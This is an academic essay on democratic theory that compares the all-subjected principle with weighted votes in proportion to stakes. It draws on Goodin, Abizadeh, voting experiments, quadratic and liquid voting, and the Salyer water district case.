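The all-subjected principle bases the right to vote on whom a state rules, whereas weighted votes, thresholds and separate constituencies all start from how much a decision affects people. Goodin and Arrhenius, who criticise the principle in a chapter of Bowman's collection *Studies on the Democratic Boundary Problem* (2022), define it as the view that all and only the people who would be subject to a law should have a vote on enacting it. In the usual sense, a person is subject to a law if it places her under an obligation. On this view the farmers upstream may deserve compensation, but they have no claim to vote on the dam, because the building country's parliament hasn't ordered them to do anything.

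The case for the all-subjected principle rests on the difference between changing someone's circumstances and commanding them. A baker who opens a better shop across the road may ruin her rival, but hardly anyone thinks the rival should vote on her opening hours. A state that taxes or conscripts people tells them what to do and punishes them if they refuse. Rousseau and Kant thought that free people must give laws to themselves, and citizens can do this together if the people who make the rules also have to follow them. In South Africa under apartheid, only people who were not black could vote on laws that applied only to black people, and the principle directly explains why that was wrong.

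Abizadeh (2008), in *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion*, describes a slave whose enlightened master gives her plenty of worthwhile choices. She doesn't want to leave him, but he would beat her if she tried. The threat subjects her to his will even if it never changes what she does.

The example is also a good argument against weighted votes. The slave has almost no stake in the rule against escaping, because she would stay anyway. Brighouse and Fleurbaey could reply that independence is part of human flourishing and so belongs in her stake. But everyone has this interest in not living under someone else's will, and it is hard to see why one person's should be larger than another's. To that extent, the interest supports equal votes.

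### Why the principle seems to restore a boundary

Most of a state's laws bind people on its territory. Drivers have to obey Swedish traffic law in Sweden but not in Australia, so Sweden can keep a single electoral register of manageable size, which leaves out the foil-buyers on other continents.

The principle also seems to avoid the circularity that led Goodin towards a world electorate, because the same people are subject to the country's laws whichever valley the parliament chooses for its dam.

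In *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, Goodin suggests Japan just before Commodore Perry arrived as a country for which the difference between the two principles would not matter. If a government neither rules nor affects anyone abroad, the people it affects and the people it rules are the same. The two principles include different people only when a country's actions reach beyond its borders.

Defenders of the all-subjected principle often add that it fits existing democracies better than the all-affected principle does. Goodin and Arrhenius think this depends on how one reads the law. The United Kingdom's Road Traffic Act of 1988, for example, forbids driving with an unbelted child under fourteen in the front seat.

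| Reading of the law | Whom it binds |
|---|---|
| Narrow | People in the UK who drive with a child in the front seat |
| Wide | Everyone on earth, since everyone must use the seat belt if they ever drive in the UK with a child in front |
| Mixed | Everyone in the UK, including people who never drive |

On the narrow reading, a law gives a person a duty only once she meets its conditions. Only women would then have had a vote on Saudi Arabia's former ban on women driving, which may seem right. But polluters could also vote on a pollution law while the people who drink the water could not. On the wide reading, everyone already has a conditional duty, so the whole world gets a vote.

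Only the mixed reading comes close to the electorates that democracies have now, and even it would enfranchise resident foreigners. Goodin and Arrhenius object that it assumes the boundary it was supposed to justify. People can move to the United Kingdom just as they can learn to drive, so the mixed reading needs a reason why being able to learn to drive earns a vote and being able to move does not. It would also, oddly, give the people who drink the water a vote because they might one day own a factory, rather than because a factory might poison them.

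The best answer is that people are subject to a whole legal system, not to one law at a time. A state can make laws for its residents on taxes, schools, marriage and nearly everything else, and it can change those laws next year. A foreign state has no such general authority over an Australian in Australia. A resident who never drives still deserves a vote on traffic law because she lives under the authority that makes it.

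Goodin and Arrhenius reply that someone must then decide how much of the legal system has to bind a person before she gets a vote. Tourists have to obey local law, but few people would give them a vote. Someone who spends six months of every year in South Africa is a harder case. Counting the laws that bind her won't help, because a parliament can put the same duties into one statute or ten. Asking how important those laws are to her means measuring effects again. The objection isn't decisive, since most people live in one country nearly all the time and a rough residence rule would settle most cases. But if subjection comes in degrees, equal votes don't automatically follow from it.

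### Border guards and laws that reach abroad

Abizadeh argues that states owe foreigners a say over border controls. In his view, democracy requires a state to justify its use of coercive power to everyone over whom it uses that power, by letting them take part in the decision. Because border controls subject foreigners as well as citizens to coercion, he concludes that a state has no democratic right to control its borders alone.

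Abizadeh distinguishes between coercing someone and subjecting her to coercion. The law against murder subjects everyone to coercion, including people who would never kill and murderers who get away with it. American border law does the same to four Zambians: one whom guards turn back, one who stays at home for fear of punishment, one who crosses illegally, and one who has never thought of going. The United States has authorised its agents to use force against all four if they try to cross without permission. Abizadeh concludes that citizens and foreigners should control entry jointly, or that institutions that give foreigners a voice should delegate this power to individual states.

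The political theorist David Miller replied that immigration controls are not coercive, because they stop people from doing one thing and leave them free to do many others. Abizadeh answered him in *Democratic Legitimacy and State Coercion* (2010). He had already argued in 2008 that a threat of force takes away a person's independence however many good options she has left. That seems right about the slave, but it is harder to believe about a contented Zambian farmer whose only connection with American border law is that she would break it if she flew to Texas without a visa.

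*Democratic Legitimacy and Coercively Enforced Borders*, a critique of Abizadeh, argues that coercion requires a democratic justification only to people subject to it involuntarily and indefinitely. On this view, tourists are owed no such justification, because they chose to come and will soon leave. It is less clear that the same is true of would-be migrants, who did not choose to be born outside a border that may keep them out for life.

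Abizadeh also considers the objection that citizens have more at stake in their country's borders than foreigners do. He replies that this isn't always true, since some migrants risk their lives to cross, but he finds some truth in it. He suggests giving the weakest rights of participation to foreigners who would gain little from entering, stronger rights to those for whom entry is a valuable option, and even stronger rights to those who lack an adequate range of options without it. Citizens would perhaps have the greatest say. Coercion would still determine who gets a say, but the effect on a person's life would help determine how large it is. This brings Abizadeh close to proportional influence, although his argument began by setting effects aside.

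Borders are only one way states rule people abroad. States have long claimed the right to prosecute foreigners who counterfeit their currency, wherever they do it, and any state's courts could try a pirate. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 forbids anyone in the world to give material support to terrorists. Goodin argued in 2016 that if people should have a vote on the laws that bind them, everyone in the world should have a vote on laws like these. The laws bind foreigners who may never be prosecuted, just as they bind citizens, most of whom never will be.

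Such laws also bring back the circularity. Suppose a parliament is choosing between a ban on online betting that binds only residents and one that binds everyone on earth. Foreigners are subject to the law only if the parliament chooses the worldwide ban, so the list of voters again depends on the result. The natural solution, which Goodin used for affected interests, is to include everyone whom any available option would bind. Foreigners would then have a vote whenever a worldwide law is on the agenda.

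A defender of the principle can accept this and still keep most of the boundary. In *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, Goodin himself says that the reach of such laws may justify a vote only on those laws. Foreigners could then vote on the terrorism law, while residents voted on everything. But foreigners would then have a vote on some laws that hardly any of them will ever break, and none on decisions that could ruin them. The farmers would be entitled to vote if the building country passed a law ordering them off their land, but not if it flooded the land instead, even though they would lose the same fields.

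Abizadeh's definition of coercion might include the farmers after all. It covers physical force that restricts the space in which a person can move, and flooding a field to make a reservoir arguably does that. But if building a reservoir coerces the people it displaces, running a factory that makes a valley too poisonous to live in probably coerces its residents too, and the distinction between coercing people and affecting them badly largely disappears. Goodin and Arrhenius add that a government can go to war or withdraw from a treaty without passing any law, yet people seem to have as strong a claim to control those decisions as to control legislation. Being subject to a state's commands is a very good reason to have a say in them, but it is much less plausible that it is the only reason.

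### Unequal votes and equal standing

Another argument for equal votes rests on relational egalitarianism rather than coercion. Relational egalitarians, such as the philosophers Elizabeth Anderson and Niko Kolodny, care less about whether people have equal money or welfare than about whether they live together as equals. Kolodny writes that "if a procedure gives anyone a say, it should give everyone an equal say" (quoted in Bengtson 2020, *Differential Voting Weights and Relational Egalitarianism*). Anderson likewise thinks that every citizen is entitled to the same number of votes.

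They worry about unequal power between people. If my neighbour has two votes and I have one, she has more power than I do over rules we both have to live by. If votes were unequal throughout society, some people would stand above others, as they do in an aristocracy. Better results would not remove this objection, just as a servant is still a servant even though he may be better off in a well-run household than in a house of his own. Brighouse and Fleurbaey reply to the argument from equal respect that people have unequal stakes. That doesn't fully answer the objection about power, because people with little at stake can also object to living under the power of others.

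Someone might try to satisfy Kolodny and Anderson by giving everyone enough of a say while letting some people have more. Bengtson and Nielsen, in *Having enough of a say*, distinguish this view from political equality. But the view may still lead to equal votes, because the value of a vote depends on how many votes other people have. One vote is worth much less to me if each of my neighbours has a hundred.

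Bengtson also wants equal relations but thinks unequal votes are compatible with them if the weights follow stakes. He would not defend giving white people extra votes for being white, since that plainly ranks people, whereas weighting by stakes applies one rule to everybody. A farmer with thousands of votes on the dam does not become the superior of a citizen with one. Bengtson argues that people can regard one another as moral, epistemic and social equals under such a system. He even thinks that weighted votes are sometimes more just by the standard of equal relations. The dam may be such a case, since a million people who can flood a thousand farms for slightly cheaper electricity already have a great deal of power over the farmers.

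This reply is convincing when stakes shift, so that I have more votes than you today and fewer tomorrow. It is less convincing when the same group always has more at stake. Suppose a town has 60 people on a hillside and 40 beside a river, and the two groups disagree on every question. Each riverside resident always has 2 units at stake and each hillside resident has 1. With weighted votes, the riverside wins every time by 80 to 60, and a hillside resident counts for half as much as a riverside resident for the rest of her life.

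Equal votes wouldn't end this pattern of permanent winners and losers. Hillside residents would win every vote 60 to 40, and after a hundred votes each riverside resident would have lost 200 units, whereas under weighted votes each hillside resident would have lost 100. Kolodny and Anderson can fairly say that under equal votes no individual has more power than any other, and that riverside residents lose only because fewer people agree with them, though that is little consolation to those residents. Abizadeh also insists on political equality, but thinks an entrenched majority violates it by simply imposing its laws on an entrenched minority.

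Whether the weights make the hillside residents inferior depends on why the riverside residents always have more at stake. Suppose the riverside residents are poor, live in houses that flood, and depend on the town for medical care. Their extra votes partly make up for a weak position, and no hillside resident would change places with them to get the votes. Suppose instead that they own the hotels, the warehouses and most of the land, which is why every decision matters more to them. The hillside residents already depend on them for work and housing, and would then live under their laws too. In that second case Kolodny and Anderson are right, even if officials have measured everyone's stakes correctly.

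So whether the extra votes reinforce power a group already has matters more than whether the same group keeps getting them. Bengtson's reply works for people who have high stakes because they are vulnerable, but not for people who have high stakes because they own a great deal. One compromise is to keep equal votes for ordinary legislation and weight votes only on particular decisions where some people plainly have much more to lose. The town could then give riverside residents extra votes on flood defences but not on ordinary legislation.

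The farmers upstream are in the vulnerable group and will have more at stake than the citizens in nearly every decision about the river, but this hardly makes them the citizens' superiors. The argument from equal standing leaves open whether they should have a vote, because "everyone" in Kolodny's sentence could mean everyone subject to the law or everyone the decision affects. If "everyone" includes the farmers, they get one vote each and lose by a million to a thousand.

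### Two experiments

Whether people experience unequal votes as an insult is partly an empirical question. *Egalitarian vs. proportional voting in various contexts* (Dimdins, Montgomery and Norell, 2011) reports two relevant experiments, one of which Berndt Rasmussen cites in favour of weighted votes.

In one study, 30 psychology students in Stockholm voted on ten local questions, such as a congestion tax and cheaper public transport for students. Each student voted in three ways: with one vote per question, with ten votes that they could save on some questions and use on others, and with 100 votes to divide as they liked. They rated each procedure from 1 to 10 on how just it was and how satisfied they were with it. Later they saw the three sets of results, without knowing which procedure had produced which, and rated how well each set reflected their own opinions.

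| Procedure | Justice | Satisfaction | Result reflects own opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per question | 6.87 | 6.83 | 6.46 |
| Ten votes, which voters could save | 5.70 | 5.90 | 7.04 |
| 100 votes to divide freely | 5.97 | 6.07 | 6.89 |

The students gave the equal procedure slightly higher marks for justice and satisfaction, but in a group this small the differences could easily be due to chance. They gave slightly higher marks to the results of the other two procedures. That difference only just reached statistical significance, and Dimdins and colleagues advise caution about it. The procedure did not change which side won on any of the ten questions. But when students could save votes, only half voted on surveillance cameras, compared with 93 per cent under the ordinary procedure.

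All three procedures gave every student the same total number of votes. The experiment therefore tested something like Goodin and Tanasoca's equal totals, which Kolodny and Anderson have less reason to object to. It could not show whether people would accept a neighbour having more votes than they do.

The other experiment came closer to addressing that question. In it, 102 psychology and education students in Latvia ranked five ways of voting on a building project in a city. The table shows how many votes each resident would get under each.

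| Where the resident lives | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next to the site | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Elsewhere in the district | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Elsewhere in the city | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Schemes D and E were the most popular, with no significant difference between them. The equal scheme, A, came next, about level with B, and C came last. Some students read that the project would lower the value of flats next to the site by 20,000 euros and of other flats in the district by 2,000. Others read that values would rise by the same amounts, and a control group learned only how far people lived from the site. Students who were told about the price changes liked E more than the control group did, whether prices rose or fell. But they judged an industrial park, while the control group judged a housing complex, so the price information may not explain the whole difference.

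Price information made scheme E more popular, but E is still far from proportional. If votes were proportional to losses, a resident next to the site would have ten votes for every one held by someone elsewhere in the district, and people in the rest of the city would have none. Scheme E gives these groups three, two and one votes respectively. Dimdins and colleagues suggest that participants wanted everyone to take part, even people with no obvious stake, and wanted those with more to lose to have extra votes. That is closer to equal votes with a supplement than to Brighouse and Fleurbaey's principle.

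The questionnaire may also have encouraged this answer, because it described the schemes as ways to give the most affected people their say. Students at one university are a poor guide to how a whole population would react, especially as left-leaning students in Stockholm tended to like the flexible procedures more than right-leaning ones did. A single building project is also an easy case for weights, because everybody can see who lives next to the site, and people with one vote this time may have three next time. The participants ranked the schemes as outsiders. They did not belong to a group that would have fewer votes than its neighbours year after year, and they did not have to share a national vote with foreigners.

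## Who decides how much is at stake for each person

Some of the students in the Latvian experiment read figures showing how much the residents stood to gain or lose. In a real dispute, someone has to produce such figures, and the people affected will argue about them.

Suppose 1,000 people in a town want to divert water from a river to irrigate their gardens. A hundred people in a village downstream oppose this because their crops need the water. Each townsperson would gain 1 unit of well-being. Votes weighted by stakes would stop the diversion if each villager would lose more than 10 units and allow it if each would lose less. The villagers say they would lose 12 units each, but the townspeople say the loss would be 8.

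The two groups could vote on which figure to use, but they would need weights for that vote too. Since the figure determines whether the diversion goes ahead, each person has as much at stake in the choice of figure as in the diversion. If the villagers have 8 votes each, the townspeople win by 1,000 to 800 and adopt the figure of 8. If the villagers have 12 votes each, they win by 1,200 to 1,000 and adopt 12. The vote therefore adopts whichever of the two figures was used to weight it, and splitting the difference at 10 produces a tie. An earlier vote on the weights for this one would have the same problem, and so would any vote before that.

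This regress resembles the one about who belongs in the demos, but it arises even when everyone agrees about who is affected. There may well be a correct figure, since the villagers need a certain amount of water and would suffer to some degree without it. But a weighted vote can't establish that figure, so the weights must be set in some other way.

### Interests that depend on institutions

Lagerspetz thinks that every proposal for unequal votes faces this difficulty. Before officials can set weights, people must agree on what the issue is, whose interests it affects, how large the effects are, and how to balance them fairly. But in ordinary politics, people disagree about these very things. He cites the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, who attributes the wide acceptance of majority rule to the fact that it is mechanical. An official can count votes without taking a side, but to weight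 them she must first decide how much the villagers' crops matter, which is most of what the dispute is about.

Giving each person one vote is also a way of weighting people, and here it means the townspeople win by 1,000 to 100. So the rule isn't neutral between the two groups. Its advantage is that nobody has to measure how much each person has at stake, which leaves the losers with less to dispute.

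Lagerspetz also argues that the all-affected principle can't give us a starting point free of institutions. Its supporters want to work out who should decide what from people's interests, but political institutions, mostly states, shape those interests. If the villagers had crop insurance, they might lose 8 units instead of 12, and they would lose the vote. That seems acceptable, because they would suffer less. It is more troubling if an old law forbade the villagers to irrigate, so that they never planted crops that need much water. They would have little to lose from the diversion and would get few votes, because of an earlier decision in which they may have had no say.

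The argument is strongest for interests in property, jobs and prices, which depend heavily on the law. It is weaker for interests such as health, because poisoned water makes people ill under any legal system. But most disputes involve both kinds of interest, and anyone who weights influence by people's present interests partly endorses the arrangements that produced those interests.

People who decide how stakes are measured can also choose a measure that suits them. Lagerspetz recalls that until the early twentieth century, voters in Swedish and Finnish local elections had between 1 and 100 votes, depending on how much tax they paid. Defenders argued in part that public decisions affected large taxpayers more than other people. Lagerspetz regards these systems as instruments of class domination, but he doesn't see why the all-affected principle would rule them out.

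### Justice, or equal votes on the rules

Brighouse and Fleurbaey would measure stakes by a theory of justice, although they note that Arrhenius defends the opposite view. In principle this ends the regress, because nobody has to vote on whether such a theory is true. In practice officials would have to choose a theory, and their choice can decide the vote, as it did in the square-root example with the poor person and the two rich people. Each group would probably favor the theory under which it wins.

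Another option is to hold an equal vote on the rules for setting weights, and then use those rules to weight votes in particular disputes. Under the proportionality principle itself, votes should be equal wherever stakes are roughly equal, and Brighouse and Fleurbaey think stakes are roughly equal on general questions of political organisation.

Setting the weights by an equal vote sometimes works very well. Imagine eleven villages of 100 people each and eleven proposed diversions, where each village is downstream of the other ten in exactly one case. Each diversion gives everyone upstream 1 unit and takes 12 units from everyone downstream. With one vote each, people approve all eleven diversions by 1,000 to 100. Each person then gains 1 unit ten times and loses 12 once, which leaves her 2 units worse off than with no diversions. So everyone has a reason to support a rule that gives people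 downstream more than ten votes each. If the loss were 8 units instead of 12, everyone would come out 2 units ahead, and nobody would want such a rule. In both cases people choose the right weight by an equal vote, without having to measure anyone else's loss.

It works because each person is sometimes upstream and sometimes downstream. On the original river, the same 1,000 people are always upstream, and they would outvote the other 100 to set low weights. The economist Azrieli, in *The Price of "One Person, One Vote"*, observes that when people have unequal stakes, a planner seeking the greatest total well-being would typically prefer rules that treat voters differently. He defines the price of equal votes as the fraction of expected well-being that people lose under the best rule that treats everyone alike. An equal vote on the rules can avoid that loss only if the voters want to avoid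 it, and the loss doesn't fall on people who are always upstream.

People who vote on the rules long before any dispute may not know where they or their children will live, which would make their stakes more equal. That is plausible within a country where people often move, but much less so across a border. Almost none of the million citizens who want the dam will ever farm the land it floods. Someone must also decide whether the farmers may vote on the rules at all, which is the boundary problem again.

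### A court or a panel of experts

Judges or experts with no stake in the river could set the figure instead, much as courts put figures on injuries when they award damages. A panel could publish a general scale of values for losses before any dispute arose, so that it would not know whom its figures would favour. But somebody has to appoint the panel. If the town council does, the villagers will expect a figure of 8, and the two sides will argue about appointments instead of weights. This problem remains whether the panel relies on economists, surveys or AI estimates.

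Even an impartial panel would face several difficulties described in *The Axiom of Consent* (Farzulla, 2026). This preprint starts from the principle that a commitment should bind only those who authorised it, and gives people standing according to their stakes. Farzulla warns that stakes may be incomparable. The villagers might lose a burial ground as well as their crops, and there is no obviously right way to weigh one against the other. A sum of money can fail to reflect dignity, rights and irreversible harm. Farzulla suggests that reporting such losses separately may be more honest than forcing them onto one scale. That seems right for a report, but an official who allocates votes eventually needs one number for each person.

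A decision can also change the stakes. Suppose the diversion drives the villagers into the town, where most of them find other work and after ten years would not want to go back. Their loss looks large if the panel measures it before they move, and small if the panel waits ten years. The panel has to choose a date, and if it chooses the later one, a government can discount almost any harm to people who adapt well.

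Farzulla proposes testing whether a result survives every plausible choice of scale. If credible estimates of a villager's loss range from 15 to 40 units, the villagers win on all of them and the panel doesn't need to choose. If the estimates range from 8 to 12, the villagers hold between 44 and 55 per cent of the total stake, and the panel should say that the result depends on the scale. The test is useful in clear cases, but people on the river want to know which scale is correct, and the test can't show that.

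Under the paper's own principle, nobody would need to know how large each stake is. The principle requires unanimity, so anyone with a stake can refuse, and the difference between 8 and 12 doesn't matter. A single villager could stop the diversion, but unanimity, like any absolute veto, favours whichever arrangement came first. The size of each stake matters again under majority voting, which Farzulla treats as a relaxation of the principle.

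### How accurate the weights need to be

Any panel will make mistakes, so it matters how much harm the mistakes do. Flanigan, Procaccia and Wang (2024), in *Voters with Stakes Can Ward Off Bad Candidates*, study this with a measure called *distortion*. It is based on the ratio of the total well-being the best option would produce to the total the winning option produces. A voting rule's distortion is the largest value this ratio can take, whatever people's interests are. A rule with a distortion of 1 always selects the best option. With a distortion of 3, the winner may produce only a third as much well-being as the best option would.

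Their main example is a dispute over affordable housing in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where the city proposed to allow taller buildings. They imagine a referendum with invented numbers. Ten per cent of residents are renters who may lose their homes, and each gets 100 units of benefit if the proposal passes and nothing if it fails. The other 90 per cent are homeowners worried about property values, and each gets 1 unit if it fails and nothing if it passes. For every 100 residents, accepting the proposal produces 1,000 units and rejecting it produces 90. With one vote each, the homeowners reject it by 90 to 10, even though accepting it would produce about eleven times as much benefit. The ballots would be the same if each renter had a million units at stake, so the ratio between the two totals has no upper limit. No rule that simply picks a winner from people's rankings can avoid this.

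If the city knows the stakes, the renters have 1,000 votes to the homeowners' 90 and the proposal passes. By Brighouse and Fleurbaey's theorem, a vote between two options always selects the better one if each person's vote is weighted by the difference between the options for that person. Their theorem requires a separate weight for each pair of options. Flanigan and colleagues give each voter a single weight for the whole election, however many options there are, which requires much less information but gives a weaker guarantee.

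The best rule they find is plurality voting, in which the option with the most first-choice votes wins, with each vote weighted by the gap in value between the voter's best and worst options. With m options, the distortion is at most m. When there are three, for example, we can count each voter's worst option as zero, so that her stake equals what she gets from her favourite. The winner must have at least a third of the weighted votes, so its voters get at least a third of the sum of all the stakes. No option can give people more than that sum, so the winner is at least a third as good as the best option.

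No rule of this kind can do much better. Imagine a city choosing one of four sites for a clinic, where each resident has 1 unit at stake. A third of the residents want it in the north, a third in the east and a third in the west, and everyone ranks the centre second. The centre may be almost as good for each resident as her favourite site, which would make it about three times as good overall as any other, or it may be as useless to her as her last choice. The rankings and the stakes are the same in both cases. A rule that picks the north may therefore give the city only a third of the benefit it could have had, while a rule that picks the centre may leave everyone with a useless clinic. Flanigan and colleagues prove that a rule that gives each voter a single weight cannot have a distortion below m − 1 unless it uses chance. Lotteries can do better on average, with a distortion that grows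 roughly with the square root of m.

The clinic also shows why information about stakes doesn't improve many voting rules. The Borda count gives an option 3 points for each first place, 2 for each second, 1 for each third and none for a last place. The centre gets 2 points from everyone and wins, although nobody ranked it first. If the centre is useless, the distortion is infinite, and weights can't help because everyone has the same stake. Flanigan and colleagues prove that distortion can be infinite, even with weights, under every non-random rule that can elect an option nobody ranks first, which includes most popular rules. They add that this is a worst case. In ordinary elections the winner is often the first choice of many voters, and weights may then help under these rules too.

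Their result on approximate information is more encouraging. If the weights are wrong by at most a factor of δ relative to one another, the distortion is at most δ times what it would be with perfect weights. In the housing example, the renters win as long as each has more than nine times a homeowner's weight. The true figure is a hundred, so the city could underestimate the renters' stake elevenfold and still get the right result. Organisers sometimes make rough judgments of this sort without calculating anything. Flanigan and colleagues mention an Australian deliberative poll on reconciliation with Indigenous people, whose organisers chose to give Indigenous participants more than their share of places in some discussion groups.

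In the river case, by contrast, a small error can change the result. If each villager would really lose 12 units and the panel says 8, the wrong side wins. Total well-being then falls by only 200 units, since the townspeople gain 1,000 and the villagers lose 1,200. With two options, a small error can reverse the result only if the totals on the two sides are fairly close, so it reduces total well-being only a little. Each villager still loses 12 units, though, so we should expect the fiercest quarrels about weights in cases where the weights make the least difference to total well-being.

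### Making people pay for extra votes

The villagers know better than any panel how much they need the water, but asking them won't reveal it if people get as many votes as the units they claim to have at stake. Each villager will name the largest number allowed, and so will each townsperson. This is a general problem with a single yes-or-no vote in which people have nothing to give up. If reporting a higher stake improved a person's chances of getting her way, everyone else on her side would report it too, however little they cared. Schemes that reveal stakes therefore make people give up money, or influence over something else, in exchange for extra influence.

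Under *storable votes*, which the economist Alessandra Casella proposed in 2005, people give up votes on some questions so they can cast more on others. Flanigan and colleagues describe a series of elections in which voters can save votes from earlier elections for later ones they care about more. The Stockholm students tried a version of this. If every villager sat out eleven earlier votes, each could cast twelve on the river, and the villagers would win by 1,200 to 1,000, provided the townspeople hadn't saved any votes too.

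Under *quadratic voting*, people pay with money. Posner and Weyl would let everyone buy as many votes as they liked for or against a proposal, at a price equal to the square of the number bought:

cost of v votes = v²

One vote costs 1 dollar, two cost 4 and three cost 9. The organisers then share the proceeds among the voters. If every vote had the same price, anyone who valued a vote at more than that price would keep buying until her money ran out. Under the quadratic formula, the price of a little more influence rises in proportion to the votes a person already has. For someone with v votes, it is 2v dollars per vote, so a person who cares twice as much stops at twice as many votes.

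Posner and Weyl imagine 10,000 people who value a new park at $100 each and 11,000 who would each pay $2 to avoid it. The park fails under majority rule, although it would bring a net benefit of $978,000. Suppose each voter believes that every vote she buys raises her side's chance of winning by ten percentage points. (This is far too high for 21,000 voters, but a lower figure would shrink everyone's purchases in the same proportion.) A vote is then worth $10 to a supporter, who buys votes until the marginal cost, 2v, reaches $10. She gets 5 votes for $25. A vote is worth 20 cents to an opponent, who buys a tenth of a vote for one cent. The supporters win by 50,000 votes to 1,100. If everyone gets an equal share of the proceeds, each opponent receives about $11.91, which more than covers her $2 loss from the park.

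In total, the supporters had about 45 times as much at stake as the opponents and cast about 45 times as many votes. But the scheme measures stakes by what people will pay. As Flanigan and colleagues point out, money may matter more to poorer voters, who then buy fewer votes than their stakes warrant. Suppose a villager has 12 units at stake and a townsperson has 1, but a dollar matters twenty times as much to the villager. The villager then buys only 0.6 votes for each vote the townsperson buys, and the villagers lose by 1,000 to 60, which is worse than they would do with one vote each. Posner and Weyl maintain that quadratic voting would make results fairer than they are now, which may be true among people of similar wealth but is doubtful when a rich country votes on something that would ruin poor foreigners.

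### What a fixed budget compares

The obvious remedy is to replace money with credits and give everyone the same number. Nobody can buy more, so wealth gives no advantage. The quadratic formula still applies, so a voter with 10 credits could cast three votes for one option and one for another (3² + 1² = 10).

However, with a fixed budget, votes show only how a person's stakes in different issues compare with one another. Suppose Ana has 3 units at stake in a river and 4 in a hospital, while Ben has 30 in the river and 40 in the hospital. Each has a budget of 1, so the squares of the votes they cast must add up to 1. Both do best by casting 0.6 votes on the river and 0.8 on the hospital. The votes show that each cares a third more about the hospital than about the river, but not that Ben has ten times as much at stake as Ana in both. Storable votes and any other scheme that gives everyone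 the same total voting power have the same limitation.

Flanigan and colleagues use a budget of this kind for cases in which officials have no information about stakes, or could not publicly justify giving a group extra votes. People divide their budget among several elections held at once. The analysis assumes that they rank the options honestly, care only about their own interests, and think all possible votes by other people equally likely. A further assumption, which the paper labels "Not mathematicians", is that people believe their chance of changing an election's result rises in proportion to the weight they put on that election. Under these assumptions, each person divides her weight in proportion to her stakes, measured by the gap between her favourite option and the average of the others.

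The distortion in each election is at most δm², where m is the number of options and δ is now the largest ratio between two voters' total stakes across all the elections. With three options and totals that differ by at most a factor of two, the winner may still be eighteen times worse than the best option. This guarantee is weak, but giving each person one vote provides none. Flanigan and colleagues present the scheme only as a proof of concept.

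To keep δ small, organisers have to choose a set of issues that gives everyone a similar total. One suggestion in the paper is to combine a vote on public transport, which matters most to people without cars, with a vote on which potholes to fix, which matters most to drivers. But some drivers live beside a planned transit stop and have a lot at stake in both votes. Adding a third issue to even out the totals may create a new gap between people without cars and the other drivers.

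The result on the river depends on what else is on the ballot. Suppose the villagers care only about the river, so each puts her whole vote on it. If the townspeople also have no other issue, they win by 1,000 to 100, as they would with one vote each. If the ballot also includes a tram line in which each townsperson has 10 units at stake and the villagers have none, each townsperson puts nearly all her weight on the tram and only about 0.0995 of a vote on the river, and the villagers win by 100 to 99.5. So whoever decides whether the tram line goes on the ballot also decides what happens to the river. Nobody has set any weights, but both groups now have the same reasons to fight over the agenda as they had to fight over the figures 8 and 12.

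### Handing votes to people with more at stake

Delegation could also give people with higher stakes more votes, without officials, money or a budget. Under *liquid democracy*, everyone starts with one vote and can either cast it or hand it to someone else. *Proportionality in Liquid Democracy and Representative Democracy* (Ade, Michelini and Vigiani, 2022) compares this with a system in which only a fixed group of politicians can vote.

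In their example, a city must decide whether a new airport should have one, two, three or four runways. Bob lives next to the site, studies the plans and concludes that a single runway would be best for him. Alice lives on the other side of the city and has worked out only that she doesn't want four. She would accept Bob's choice, and he has a clearer view than anyone else she could agree with, so she gives him her vote. Dylan, who has nothing at stake and would accept anything, does the same. Two other residents vote for themselves, so Bob has three of the five votes. If Dylan were the only politician in a representative system, he would cast all five.

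In the model, people with more at stake put more effort into forming an opinion, so each extra unit of stake lets a person rule out one more option. Ade and colleagues prove that people with higher stakes always have more votes on average under liquid democracy. This can fail under representative democracy, no matter who the politicians are. Their counterexample has three people, with stakes of 1, 2 and 3, choosing among five options. They call votes "proportional" to stakes as long as expected votes rise with stakes, even if someone with twice the stake doesn't have twice the votes.

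The proof also assumes that everyone knows which options everyone else would accept. It treats all combinations of opinions as equally likely, so a person's side can't be inferred from her stake. In the river case it can, because everyone with a large stake opposes the diversion and everyone with a small one supports it. The model can't represent this dispute with only two options, since the only stakes it then allows are 0 and 1.

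A townsperson who knows she wants the water has no selfish reason to give her vote to a villager. The villagers could collect votes from people who don't care either way, but everyone in the town cares a little. Flanigan and colleagues imagine a more public-spirited society, in which people give their votes to whoever has the most at stake because they think those people deserve the most influence. To stop the diversion, the villagers would need 451 of the 1,000 townspeople to give them their votes.

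## What existing weighted votes show

Organisations that weight votes usually base the weights on something they can look up, such as the value of a person's land, the size of a country's economy or the number of its people. They rarely try to measure well-being.

### Votes by the value of land

The Tulare Lake Basin Water Storage District in California stored river water and delivered it to 193,000 acres of farmland. Only 77 people lived there, 18 of them children. Landowners could vote for the directors whether or not they lived in the district, with one vote for every 100 dollars of assessed land value. Companies could vote too, and the largest, the J.G. Boswell Company, had 37,825 votes. Most of the residents worked for one of the four companies that farmed 85 per cent of the land, and almost none of the residents could vote.

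Several landowners and residents sued, arguing that the Constitution entitled residents to an equal vote. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the scheme by six votes to three in *Salyer Land Co. v. Tulare Water District* (1973). In the 1960s the justices had required equal votes for state legislatures and county governments, but in 1968 they left open whether a body with a narrower purpose could give "greater influence to the citizens most affected" by its work. That is close to asking whether the Constitution allows the proportionality principle.

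Justice William Rehnquist, writing for the majority, relied mainly on who paid. The district charged the cost of its projects to the land in proportion to the benefits. For one project costing about 2.5 million dollars, the charge was 13.26 dollars an acre. Boswell therefore owed 817,685 dollars, while three smallholders with less than four acres between them owed 46 dollars in total and had one vote each. Votes matched payments for this project fairly closely, at about 22 dollars a vote for Boswell and 15 for the smallholders.

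Rehnquist also thought that landowners would never have let the district borrow against their land unless they had a dominant voice in running it. He granted that the district's work might affect residents, but it also affected shoppers in distant cities, who would pay more for food if the farms' costs rose. He thought an argument for giving residents a vote went too far if it also applied to those shoppers. Goodin would let the shoppers vote. If votes were proportional to stakes, they would have far less say than a resident whose house may flood.

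Justice William Douglas's dissent describes such a flood. In 1952, water managers had protected the basin by storing river water in Buena Vista Lake. In 1969, the district's directors considered a motion to do this again and voted six to four to shelve it. Boswell, which had enough votes to choose a majority of the directors, held a long lease on farmland in the Buena Vista basin, and water there would have interfered with its next crop. Floodwater then covered 88,000 of the district's acres. Ellison, one of the residents who sued, had a house 15½ feet below the flood's crest but no vote, because he owned no farmland. The district had last held an election for directors in 1947.

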